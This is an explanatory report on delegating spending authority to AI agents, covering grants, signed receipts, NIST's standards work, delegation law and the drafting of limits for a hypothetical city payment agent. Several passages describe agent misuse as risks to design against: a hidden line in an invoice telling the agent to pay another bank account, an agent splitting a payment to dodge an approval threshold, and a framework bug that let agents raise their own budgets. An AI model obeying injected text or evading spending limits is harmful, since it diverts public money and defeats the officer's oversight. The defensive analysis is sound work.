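# Delegated authority for AI agents: grants, receipts and policy versions

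## What it means to delegate authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that takes actions such as paying an invoice, changing a record or ordering a part, as well as producing text. Delegated authority is a right to act that one party gives to another, usually with limits. People have long delegated authority to clerks, deputies and estate agents, and a body of law has developed to govern these arrangements. When a company officer or a public official lets an AI agent pay bills, the agent uses part of that person's authority. An auditor, a court or an unpaid supplier may later ask which part of that authority the agent used and which rules applied on the day.

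In many current deployments, nobody could determine what authority an agent was given. The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it an employee's login. The agent then opens the accounts system under the employee's name, and the system records that name in its log. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a reader of that log cannot tell whether the employee started the action, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The log also doesn't record what the employee delegated, which may have been a careful instruction with a spending limit or one line typed in a hurry. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people giving agents their personal and company credentials has quickly become common.

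### A city finance officer and a payment agent

In a hypothetical case, a city's finance officer lets an AI agent pay approved suppliers from 1 October to 31 December 2026, up to $5,000 per payment and $40,000 per calendar month. The grant is the act of giving this limited authority, and its scope is the operations, resources and amounts it covers.

The city also has a payments policy, separate from the grant. Policy 7 requires the officer's approval for any payment above $4,500. Policy 8, which takes effect at 00:00 on 15 November, lowers that threshold to $3,000.

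The agent may pay a $4,200 invoice alone on Friday 13 November, but on Monday 16 November paying it requires the officer's approval, although the grant has not changed. Throughout the quarter, a $4,800 invoice needs approval and a $5,200 invoice falls outside the grant. To judge the $4,200 payment a year later, an auditor therefore needs the grant, the time of the decision and the policy version, meaning the exact text of the rules in force at that time.

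### Capability, authentication, authority and intent

Capability is what the agent's access lets it do. Suppose the city's payment system has a single setting for outside software, "may create payments", with no ceiling. An agent with that access can send $50,000 to a company unknown to the city, even though the officer allowed it to pay only approved suppliers, up to $5,000. A human clerk with the same access would know the difference, and professional norms and personal accountability would usually keep the clerk within the officer's limits. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that software lacks these restraints. Unless someone builds explicit checks and limits, they argue, nothing separates authority from capability, and the system acts to the limit of what it can do. In an everyday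 example from FedScoop, a purchasing specialist can reach several document stores. An agent summarising documents in one of them may need to read one dataset, but it doesn't need to modify records or query the rest just because that would make the job easier.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The payment agent might prove that it holds a particular key, which establishes which agent it is but not whether it may make this payment. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies addressed this gap in "Identity Is Not Authority", a reply to NIST's August post. Many agents are not even properly authenticated. Many carry an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program presents to a service. As NIST points out, any person or program that obtains the key can use it, so the key does not identify who is making the request.

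Authority is the right to act. Bucci and Lu hold that it comes from a role, a contract, a statute or some other legal relationship, and that no automated system generates its own. In their view, a system can only exercise authority passed to it by a principal, the person or organisation whose authority is in use. An agent can do a task correctly without having the right to do it. If the agent pays the correct supplier the correct amount on 4 January 2027, the payment is accurate but unauthorised, because the grant ran out on 31 December.

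The remaining question is intent, meaning whether anyone wanted this particular thing done. Say an approved supplier sends the same $2,800 bill twice under two invoice numbers. The agent can pay the second one, it has proved which agent it is, and the payment is within the grant and below the approval threshold of either policy, but nobody at the city wanted to pay twice. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, told an industry conference that agents can show they logged in with a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) while nobody has verified their specific intent. The problem is real, though Forrest has an interest in it because his company sells identity checks.

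Intent is also the hardest of the four to record. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how organisations can make sure that agents log both actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. An agent's statement of its purpose may help an investigator find out what went wrong, but it is weak evidence of what the officer wanted, because it comes from the same model that produced the actions. The only reliable record of the officer's wishes is what the officer wrote down, in the grant or in an approval of a specific payment.

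### Delegation and impersonation

An agent impersonates a person when the service it uses cannot tell the two apart. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) observe that agents often work this way now, and recommend replacing impersonation with "true delegation", in which the agent proves what its principal has allowed and remains identifiable as separate from that principal. In the city's log, impersonation produces the entry "finance officer paid $4,200", while delegation produces something like "payment agent paid $4,200 for the finance officer, under grant 17". Here "grant 17" is the authority identifier, a unique reference that links an action to the grant behind it.

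An agent can impersonate an employee by using a shared password or, less obviously, by running on the employee's own computer under the employee's user account. NIST notes that many developers prefer to work the second way, and that it lets the agent impersonate the user and act with all of the user's broad access. Impersonation also makes the agent's authority awkward to withdraw. If the payment agent uses the finance officer's login, the city can stop the agent only by locking out the officer.

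The advantage of impersonation is that it already works with every system that has a login page, and NIST does not dispute this. In its post, NIST accepts that the secure method must also be easy for consumers, or they will keep sharing credentials. Companies control their own agents, but an online shop has little or no control over its customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from humans.

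### From the principal to the service

Four parties are involved when the city pays a supplier through an AI agent. The city is the principal, and it acts through the finance officer, whose authority comes from their post. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the agent, which might be a software company or the city's own IT department. The agent decides on a payment and requests it. The service, here the payment system, carries it out.

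The operator controls the agent's software, its instructions and usually its keys, so anyone who can change those can spend within the officer's grant. This is easy to overlook because the officer may never deal with the operator. Hushmesh, a company that commented on NIST's post, made the general point that an agent in effect inherits the trust boundary of whoever creates and operates it, including the infrastructure, staff and key management. A service that accepts a payment request from the agent is trusting all of that as well.

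The chain of delegation can grow, as when the payment agent hands invoice checking to another agent. Under the rule of attenuation, a party may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The payment agent could let a helper pay bills up to $1,000, but not a $6,000 bill, which it has no authority to pay itself.

Instructions tend to lose detail as they are delegated. Bucci and Lu point out that credentials and tokens reduce a richer legal and organisational arrangement to something a machine can process. "Pay approved suppliers for work the city has received" may reach the payment system as "may create payments", and the agent can then comply with the technical permission while departing from what the officer meant. For the same reason, they treat the ability to reconstruct the chain of delegation afterwards as something to design in from the start. If nobody can trace an action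 back to the principal, the basis for its authority is unclear, even if the action was sensible.

On Bucci and Lu's account, a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of something. By that test, an agent that only gives advice does not exercise authority and so would not need a grant. The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply in practice. An agent that prepares a batch of forty payments for the officer to approve with one click is formally an adviser, but if the officer always approves, the agent is in effect choosing the payments. NIST warns of this habit, which it calls consent fatigue.

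### Two kinds of receipt

Showing later what happened requires two signed records. A delegation receipt records the grant and is made before the agent acts. For the city, it would hold the officer's and agent's identities, the dates, the two spending limits and the restriction to approved suppliers. The Delegation Receipt Protocol, a recent proposal, takes its name from this record. An action receipt records one action or one refusal and is made when the system decides on it or carries it out. If the payment system turns down a $5,200 invoice, that refusal gets a receipt too.

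An auditor needs both the delegation receipt, which records what the officer permitted, and the action receipts, which record what the agent did. The action receipts alone might show that the agent paid forty invoices, but not that anyone allowed it to. Every action receipt includes the authority identifier, which links it to the delegation receipt.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The SHA-256 function turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing "$4,500" to "$4,600" in the text of policy 7 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A receipt can carry the hash of policy 7 in place of the full text, and an auditor who later receives a document labelled "policy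 7" can hash it and compare. A match shows that the text is the same, but not who wrote it, when, or whether it was ever in force. Hashes are also poor at hiding data when there are few possible inputs. There are only 500,000 amounts from $0.01 to $5,000.00, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the one that matches. Designers who need secrecy mix a random value into the input first.

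A digital signature ties a text to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that others can have. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the text. Checking software takes the text, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. Changing one character of the text turns a yes into a no. A yes means that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but it does not identify that person. If the agent can use the finance officer's private key, it can sign its own grant, which recreates the shared-login problem. So the agent must not have access to the officer's private key, and the city needs a dependable record of which public key belongs to which person. The date inside a signed text proves little by itself, since the signer can type any date.

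An append-only log is a record to which people and systems can add entries, but in which nobody can alter or remove an entry without detection. It is usually built as a chain of hashes. With each entry eₙ, the log stores the value hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later hash. An operator holding the only copy can still change entry 40 and recompute the rest. To guard against this, the latest hash is given at regular intervals to someone outside, such as the city's auditor, who can then detect a rewritten history. A variant arranges the hashes in a tree, so that a checker can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries using about 20 hashes instead of the whole log. No arrangement of hashes can reveal that an entry was never written.

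### Authority context

"Authority context" has no settled definition. NIST's post uses the term "authorization context" when describing a specification that carries it between agents. Bucci and Lu describe much the same material without naming it: what authority the system asserted, under what conditions, and at what point in the chain the decision was made. Here, the term means the facts a system gathers at the moment of an action to judge whether the agent has authority for it. The facts for the $4,200 invoice on 16 November are below, with invented figures for the month so far.

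| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Grant | Payments to approved suppliers, 1 October to 31 December 2026 |
| Officer | The finance officer, still in post |
| Agent | The payment agent, under its own identity |
| Limits left | $5,000 for one payment; $13,700 for November, after $26,300 already paid |
| Approvals | None |
| Policy version in force | Policy 8 |
| Time | Monday 16 November 2026, 10:05 |

The right outcome is to hold the payment and ask the officer, but it would be to pay if policy 7 applied instead of policy 8. Most of these facts do not appear in the grant, and several (the amount already spent, the approvals, whether the officer is still in post) can change within the hour. A system that checks only when the agent logs in will miss these changes.

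### Where the standards stand

NIST's work on the subject began in earnest with the February 2026 concept paper, which opened a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. They proposed starting from existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 (a common protocol for giving software limited access to an account) and SPIFFE (a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs). They limited the project to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

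The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the session notes for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, puts the number at around 650, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Biometric Update reported him saying that respondents were divided on whether standards for agents should evolve from the current ones or break with them, and that more favoured evolution. Some commenters on NIST's August post favour a break. One argues that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach, as in the duplicate invoice example.

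On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles for systems of this kind, in a post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. The tenets cover consumer as well as enterprise uses, so the scope has widened since February. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them, an organisation should:

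- treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable;
- bring in a human when the stakes rise;
- keep what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try;
- record its actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter.

NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", guardrails being restraints built into or around the model. It intends the tenets to work together, and its example is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing rights the trickster lacks. In the city's case, a supplier's invoice might contain a hidden line of text telling the agent to pay a different bank account. Stopping that takes four measures together. Under delegation, the agent would have its own grant, not the officer's full rights. Under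 least privilege (giving the agent no more access than the job needs), it would have no access to suppliers' bank details. Policy separation would keep the rule outside the model, where text in an invoice cannot rewrite it. With deterministic access decisions, the same request would get the same answer every time.

The tenets are non-binding advice in a blog post. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and has made closing that gap the project's job. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on login and identity standards, described a similar gap in a submission to NIST. It said that people expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

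A September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. NIST's project page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, while the concept paper it links to still has "AI Agent" in its title. Both terms refer to the same ordinary software agents. NIST has published a summary of the responses on the project page and now takes comments on a rolling basis. The project's final product will be a practice guide with example implementations, which its laboratory will build from commercially available technology.

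## Who may delegate, and what may not be delegated

Before anyone drafts a grant for the city's payment agent, the finance officer needs to settle some legal questions, including whether the officer has the power to let software spend the city's money. Without that power, even a correctly signed grant gives the agent no authority, and the receipts will only document unauthorised payments.

### The officer's power and the right to pass it on

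In a city, the authority to make payments usually passes from state law through a charter and a council resolution to a particular post, and each step can add a limit or a condition. The council might let the finance officer approve payments up to $25,000 and keep larger ones for itself. It might also require two signatures on every payment. An agent acting under one officer's grant could not then authorize a payment alone, because it can supply only one of the signatures.

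An officer who clearly holds a power may still not be free to delegate it. The common law starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the maxim protects the principal's choice of the person whose judgment it relies on. A finance officer appointed by a council, for example, cannot hand the job to a friend. The principal can consent to further delegation, expressly or by implication, and the maxim does not cover purely ministerial acts, which call for no judgment. Where a statute confers the power, courts look in the statute for signs of consent.

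In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal explained how large government departments operate under such a rule. A food company challenged a wartime order requisitioning its factory. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, in practice a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had signed the order. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own and involves no delegation. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

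Parliament can still require a minister to decide personally. The UK Supreme Court found such a requirement in *R v Adams* (2020). A junior minister had made Gerry Adams's 1973 detention order, so the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape from detention. Parliament overrode that result for those orders in 2023. Carltona concerns ministers and their departments, so a city cannot generally rely on it. English councils use section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets them act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. The list does not include software, and Lord Greene's reasoning is hard to apply to a program because it depends on superiors who can judge an official's competence and hold the official to account.

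In *United States Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that a US federal agency may normally delegate its statutory powers to its own staff unless Congress indicated otherwise. The agency needs clear permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders, who in that case were state regulators, but outsiders may gather facts and give advice without it. An AI agent that a software company runs for an agency looks more like an outsider than a subordinate, which is a reason to limit it to those tasks unless a statute allows more.

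Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the US government, hold a narrow, personal grant of authority. Each has a warrant, a written certificate of appointment that states the limits of that authority. An officer with a $250,000 warrant cannot sign a $300,000 contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government began rewriting in 2025, defines a contracting officer as a person and has long directed appointing officials to weigh a candidate's experience, judgment, character and reputation. A contracting officer may appoint a representative to monitor a contract, but the representative cannot change its price or quantity. An AI agent can draft the contract and compare the bids, but the contracting officer cannot authorize it to sign, because only the appointing official can grant that authority.

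Suppliers bear much of the risk when an official exceeds these limits. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for insurance. The regulations excluded reseeded wheat, and after drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover. The court reasoned that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that the official lacks authority. Many state courts are similarly strict about contracts with cities. A supplier who relies on a message from a city's payment agent may therefore have less protection than one who relies on a message from a company's payment agent.

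### A company's authority matrix

Companies often record who may decide what in a delegation-of-authority matrix, a table that the board adopts. The rows are decisions, the columns are posts, and each cell holds a limit. An invented example:

| Decision | Department manager | Finance director | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice under a signed contract | $10,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
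| Sign a new contract | $5,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Add a supplier to the approved list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let software make payments | No | $5,000 a payment | $25,000 a payment |

Anything above the chief executive's limit goes to the board. The finance director may pay $250,000 personally but may let software pay only $5,000 at a time, because the power to spend is separate from the power to delegate spending. A matrix written before the company had AI agents will probably lack the bottom row. Given the maxim, the director should assume that without this row there is no authority to let software spend, and ask the board to add it.

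The matrix should record the agent's payments as a use of the finance director's authority, so that the agent's limit falls whenever the director's does. Giving the agent its own column would treat it like a post-holder. The matrix also needs a rule against splitting payments. Under the city's policy 7, an agent could pay a $9,000 invoice in two payments of $4,500, each within the $5,000 ceiling and neither above the approval threshold. An agent instructed only to get bills paid could do this without intending to cheat.

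A matrix binds the people inside the company, but outsiders often cannot see it. Under the doctrine of ostensible authority, a company can be bound by a person's acts if its words or conduct led an outsider to believe that the person could act for it, and the outsider reasonably relied on that belief. A manager who exceeds the matrix may therefore still commit the company. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether an agent's digital credential could have the same effect if it overstates what the principal allowed. If the city gives its agent a credential that reads "may create payments", with no limit on the amount, a supplier or bank could at least begin to argue that the city is bound by a payment it did not allow.

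### Passing the power to a machine

Some Australian statutes expressly allow computer programs to make official decisions. Under section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, the minister may arrange for programs under the minister's control to make decisions, and the law treats each decision as the minister's. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the head of the department a similar power. The effect is close to Carltona with a program in the official's place, except that Parliament authorised the substitution by statute.

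Such a section authorises the use of a machine but does not correct a faulty rule in the machine's program. Section 6A was in force throughout the Robodebt scheme, in which the Australian government raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across fortnights, a method that social security law did not support. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen where no such section applies. An Australian tax officer entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter to Mr Pintarich agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, inclusive of interest. He paid it. The tax office then maintained that it had never waived the interest, and the Full Federal Court agreed by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a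 conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had not gone through that process about the interest, so the letter recorded no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now decide things, which can involve no human mental input at all. Fairness also supports his view, because the majority's rule let the tax office disown a letter that it had sent and a taxpayer had acted on. But the same rule protects people in other cases. If a program refuses someone a benefit and no officer considered the claim, the person can argue that no valid refusal exists.

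The High Court declined to hear an appeal, and Blycha and colleagues were still citing the majority's view in November 2026. After Robodebt, the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions with significant effects on people. This change does not resolve the question in Pintarich.

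How far this applies to the city's payment agent depends on what the agent decides. Paying an undisputed invoice from an approved supplier, for work that a city employee has signed off, is close to a ministerial act. Deciding whether a half-finished roof counts as work received takes judgment. Blycha and colleagues argue that a person can exercise judgment in advance, by writing rules that software later applies. They compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and to whom the law fairly attributes the trades. On that view, the finance officer decides about a class of payments when making the grant. This is a reasonable answer to Pintarich for routine bills, which the officer did consider, though only as a class, but it fails for anything the officer never thought about.

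*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on US administrative law to ask how much authority people should hand to AI. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major importance it must delegate explicitly. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with humans deciding matters such as critical risk thresholds. He writes about the governance of AI systems and does not settle what a finance officer may delegate, but the lesson carries over quite well. "Pay approved suppliers for work the city has received" gives an agent a principle to follow, whereas "handle the bills sensibly" leaves it to choose one. The officer would also keep some decisions, such as adding suppliers, settling disputed invoices and changing the agent's limits.

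### What an AI agent is in law

In law, an "agent" is a person who can change the legal position of another person, the principal. The agent may be a company, but no legal system that Blycha and colleagues describe has yet given personhood to an AI system. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some organisations that run largely on software, but the recognition applies to the organisation. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law, an agent must also consent to the role and owes duties of loyalty. A program cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

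Electronic-transactions law also attributes a program's actions to the person using it, even though it calls the program an "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to initiate or respond to transactions without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew its terms. The Act attributes the resulting record to a person if it was that person's act, which, under the drafters' commentary, includes acts done through the person's electronic agent. The commentary also anticipates programs that act autonomously and invites courts to interpret the definition accordingly. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting with a plainer rule. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated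 system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

Courts and tribunals have tended to agree. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal called the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity "remarkable". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price, although no human had approved or foreseen them. The dissenting judge would have released the exchange from the trades on the ground of mistake. Blycha and colleagues think that the further programs depart from what their operators expected, the more strained it becomes to attribute a programmer's intentions to a program at the moment it trades.

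The operator can still be an agent in the legal sense, since it is usually a company. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. The firm that runs the city's payment software may therefore be the city's legal agent. Their contract should settle which of them bears the loss from a bad payment.

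### Agents that create other agents

Because software is not an agent in law, the maxim against further delegation does not apply when one AI agent creates another. Blycha and colleagues accept this, but argue that the reasons for the maxim may apply with greater force. A principal who relies on a chosen delegate has not chosen the delegate's helpers, and a program can quickly create more helpers than any principal could review. A responsible person may not even know that the helpers exist. Blycha and colleagues contrast this with a company's subsidiary, which must be registered and has its own directors.

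They trace the problem to what they call the legal attribution gap. For each act of an AI agent, it should be possible to establish in law whom the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and capacity to act, what rights and duties followed, whether anyone can enforce them, and who pays for any harm. They illustrate the gap with a payment between a bank's AI agent and a customer's. Access keys let the two programs exchange instructions, but the limits on each side's authority are recorded in paper documents and separate systems that neither program can read.

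Under the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a public register would tie each AI agent to a responsible legal person. Mandates written in both ordinary legal language and code would set what the agent may do, including whether it may create other agents. Before each act, a software check outside the agent's control would allow the act, refuse it, send it to a person or forward it for a decision elsewhere. A new agent would need its own register entry and a derived mandate before it did anything. AULA's proposers have yet to run the simulations that would measure whether it reduces harm, and they concede that it could not stop someone copying an openly available model onto hardware outside the system.

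Defenders of the existing rules can reply that attribution already covers sub-agents, however many there are. If every program is a tool of the person using it, the city is responsible for all ten sub-agents and cannot blame any of them, just as Air Canada could not blame its chatbot. Liability also gives the city a reason to restrict copying, without a new register or kind of legal document. This reply is convincing for most commercial disputes, because the injured party needs someone who must pay and the law provides one.

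The reply is weaker when nobody can discover who is using a stranger's agent, since a rule that attributes an act to the agent's user helps only someone who can find that user. The reply also does little for public bodies. A court reviewing a cancelled licence asks whether the right officer decided, and making the city pay for the mistake does not make the cancellation valid. The case for something like AULA is strongest in these two situations and much weaker for a payment agent inside one city, because the city can simply forbid its agent to create others.

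### Whether the other side must accept the grant

A grant is an arrangement between the city and its agent, and the service the agent deals with may be unable to check it. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank distinguished three legal concepts. Representation is the basis on which someone acts for another person or organisation, a mandate is a defined grant of authority, and delegation is passing that authority on where permitted. In the city, the officer's post is the basis for representation, the grant to the payment agent is the mandate, and the agent would be delegating if it handed invoice checking to another agent.

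Eichholtzer also rated how well existing public infrastructure can establish the facts that a government service needs. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives the ratings:

| What the service needs to establish | World Bank rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action, through national ID | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
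| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action falls within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These are one institution's judgments across many countries, and some countries do better. Finland's Suomi.fi service lets an online service check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. A service can also keep its own record of authorisations, or accept a signed digital document, which Eichholtzer compared to a sealed letter of authority. The World Bank advises governments to start now by deciding who issues and revokes authority, then testing one transaction from grant to withdrawal.

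The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents in July 2026. The group's first in-person meeting was scheduled for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, and the next for January in Geneva. The group does not issue binding standards, but hands its work to bodies that do. Meanwhile, there is no agreed international format a city can use to show a bank in another country what its agent may do.

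A service might refuse to deal with an agent even if it could verify the agent's grant. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the court sharply distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation, and found that Perplexity had lost its access once Amazon withdrew permission.

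On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the order. The court reasoned that the relevant party under the computer-hacking statutes was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new, and the court answered it only on the facts presented. Retail Insight Network reports that the court set no broader principle on AI agents or on liability under other laws. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

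The ruling fits the idea that software is its user's tool, but that idea also makes the user responsible for breaking the website's terms. On 20 September, Amazon cited those terms when it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, telling shoppers that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares this to stating one's name at an unmonitored door, since any program can send any text.

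Both disputes were still open in early December. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in September, and by 1 December a federal judge had narrowed it. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads can proceed. Amazon and Meta are negotiating over Muse. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that the main issues are search results and advertising, and that it was unclear on 25 November whether the companies would reach a deal. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising that a shopping agent could bypass. Better proof of a customer's authority would answer the complaint about identification, but it would not replace lost advertising revenue.

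The city is in a stronger position than an Amazon shopper because it can choose its bank and payment provider and negotiate terms with them. It still has to ask their permission, because a bank whose terms forbid customers to share login details with software may stop the payments or refuse to refund one that goes wrong.

### A checklist for the city finance officer

1. Find the charter provision, ordinance or council resolution that gives the post its power to approve payments. If there is none, stop there and ask the council.
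2. Compare its limits with the planned grant of $5,000 a payment and $40,000 a month. Look for a second-signature rule.
3. Look for permission to delegate, and check whether it extends to software. If the text mentions only officers or employees, ask the city's lawyer whether the council should pass a resolution that covers the payment agent by name.
4. Write down the decisions that stay with a person, including new suppliers, changes of bank details, disputed work, waivers of policy and any increase in the agent's limits.
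5. Prohibit split payments in the policy itself.
6. Name the person who answers for the agent's payments when the officer is on leave, and decide what happens to the grant if the officer leaves the post.
7. Check the operator's contract for who bears a loss, and for any right to change the agent without the city's consent.
8. Forbid the agent to create or instruct other agents unless the city has a specific need and can list them.
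9. Get the bank's and payment provider's agreement in writing, including how the agent must identify itself.
10. Tell suppliers what the agent cannot agree to, such as new prices or contract terms, and give them the name of a person who can.

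## Writing the grant and its receipt

Suppose the council has passed a resolution allowing the finance officer to let software pay bills, and the officer's first draft of the grant is "pay our suppliers". An experienced clerk could work from those words, filling some gaps from habit and asking about the rest. A payment system needs terms it can check each request against, using facts it can look up, to approve or refuse the payment.

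*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) calls this kind of instruction a goal and contrasts it with an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of further delegation that a task allows. If the officer supplies only the goal, the model infers the steps and so in effect decides what it may do.

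### From an instruction to limits

| Gap in "pay our suppliers" | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| Does "pay" include cancelling, refunding or rescheduling? | No, only creating payments |
| Who counts as a supplier? | Anyone on the approved list on the day of payment |
| For what? | Invoices that match a delivery record signed by a city employee |
| How much? | $5,000 a payment and $40,000 a calendar month |
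| When? | 1 October to 31 December 2026, in the city's local time |

A program can check that an employee signed the delivery record, but whether the work is finished remains the employee's judgment.

The grant can either point to the live supplier list or contain a fixed copy. If it points to the live list, anyone who can add a supplier can widen the grant without editing it. If it contains a fixed copy, the officer must sign again for every new supplier. The live list is acceptable here only because a person decides on additions and the agent cannot edit the list. Time zones can also cause a payment to be counted in the wrong month. If the city is on US Eastern time, a payment at 11:30 pm on 31 October falls at 3:30 am on 1 November in universal time, which many computer systems use. A program that ignores the difference would count the payment against November's $40,000.

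**Listed actions or general wording.** In *Overlaying Governance*, a June 2026 paper from a Huawei research centre, Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can list every operation an AI agent might attempt. They think it more practical to limit the resources the agent can reach, reusing the access rules that already apply to the person it works for. That makes sense for a general office assistant. But the payment agent needs only to read invoices, read delivery records and create payments, so the city can list its operations. Limiting only the resources would leave a gap, because access to the payment system might cover refunds and cancellations. If the city leaves out an operation the agent needs, the agent stops and someone notices.

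**Limits per payment and in total.** With only a $5,000 ceiling on each payment, an agent making 20 payments a day could spend $100,000 daily. A $40,000 monthly cap alone would allow a single payment of that size. With both limits, a faulty agent could still pay out $120,000 over the quarter, and the officer should be comfortable with that figure before signing. The $5,000 ceiling should apply to the total paid against each invoice, so that splitting a payment does not evade it.

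Enforcing a limit on a total requires a running count, which the agent should not keep. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that infrastructure outside the agent track six ceilings, including limits on irreversible effects, computing cost and the number of times authority may be passed on. The ceilings apply from the start of a session, and the agent cannot negotiate them. The city's monthly limit must last longer than any session, so the count should be kept in the payment system's records.

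Code can also fail to enforce a limit that is in the design. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework for agent sessions with budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars. Version 0.0.3 ignored an exhausted dollar budget. It also accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative share. The developers fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The city can look for similar faults in a test system by requesting a payment of $5,000.01, a negative payment and a payment that takes the month's total past $40,000.

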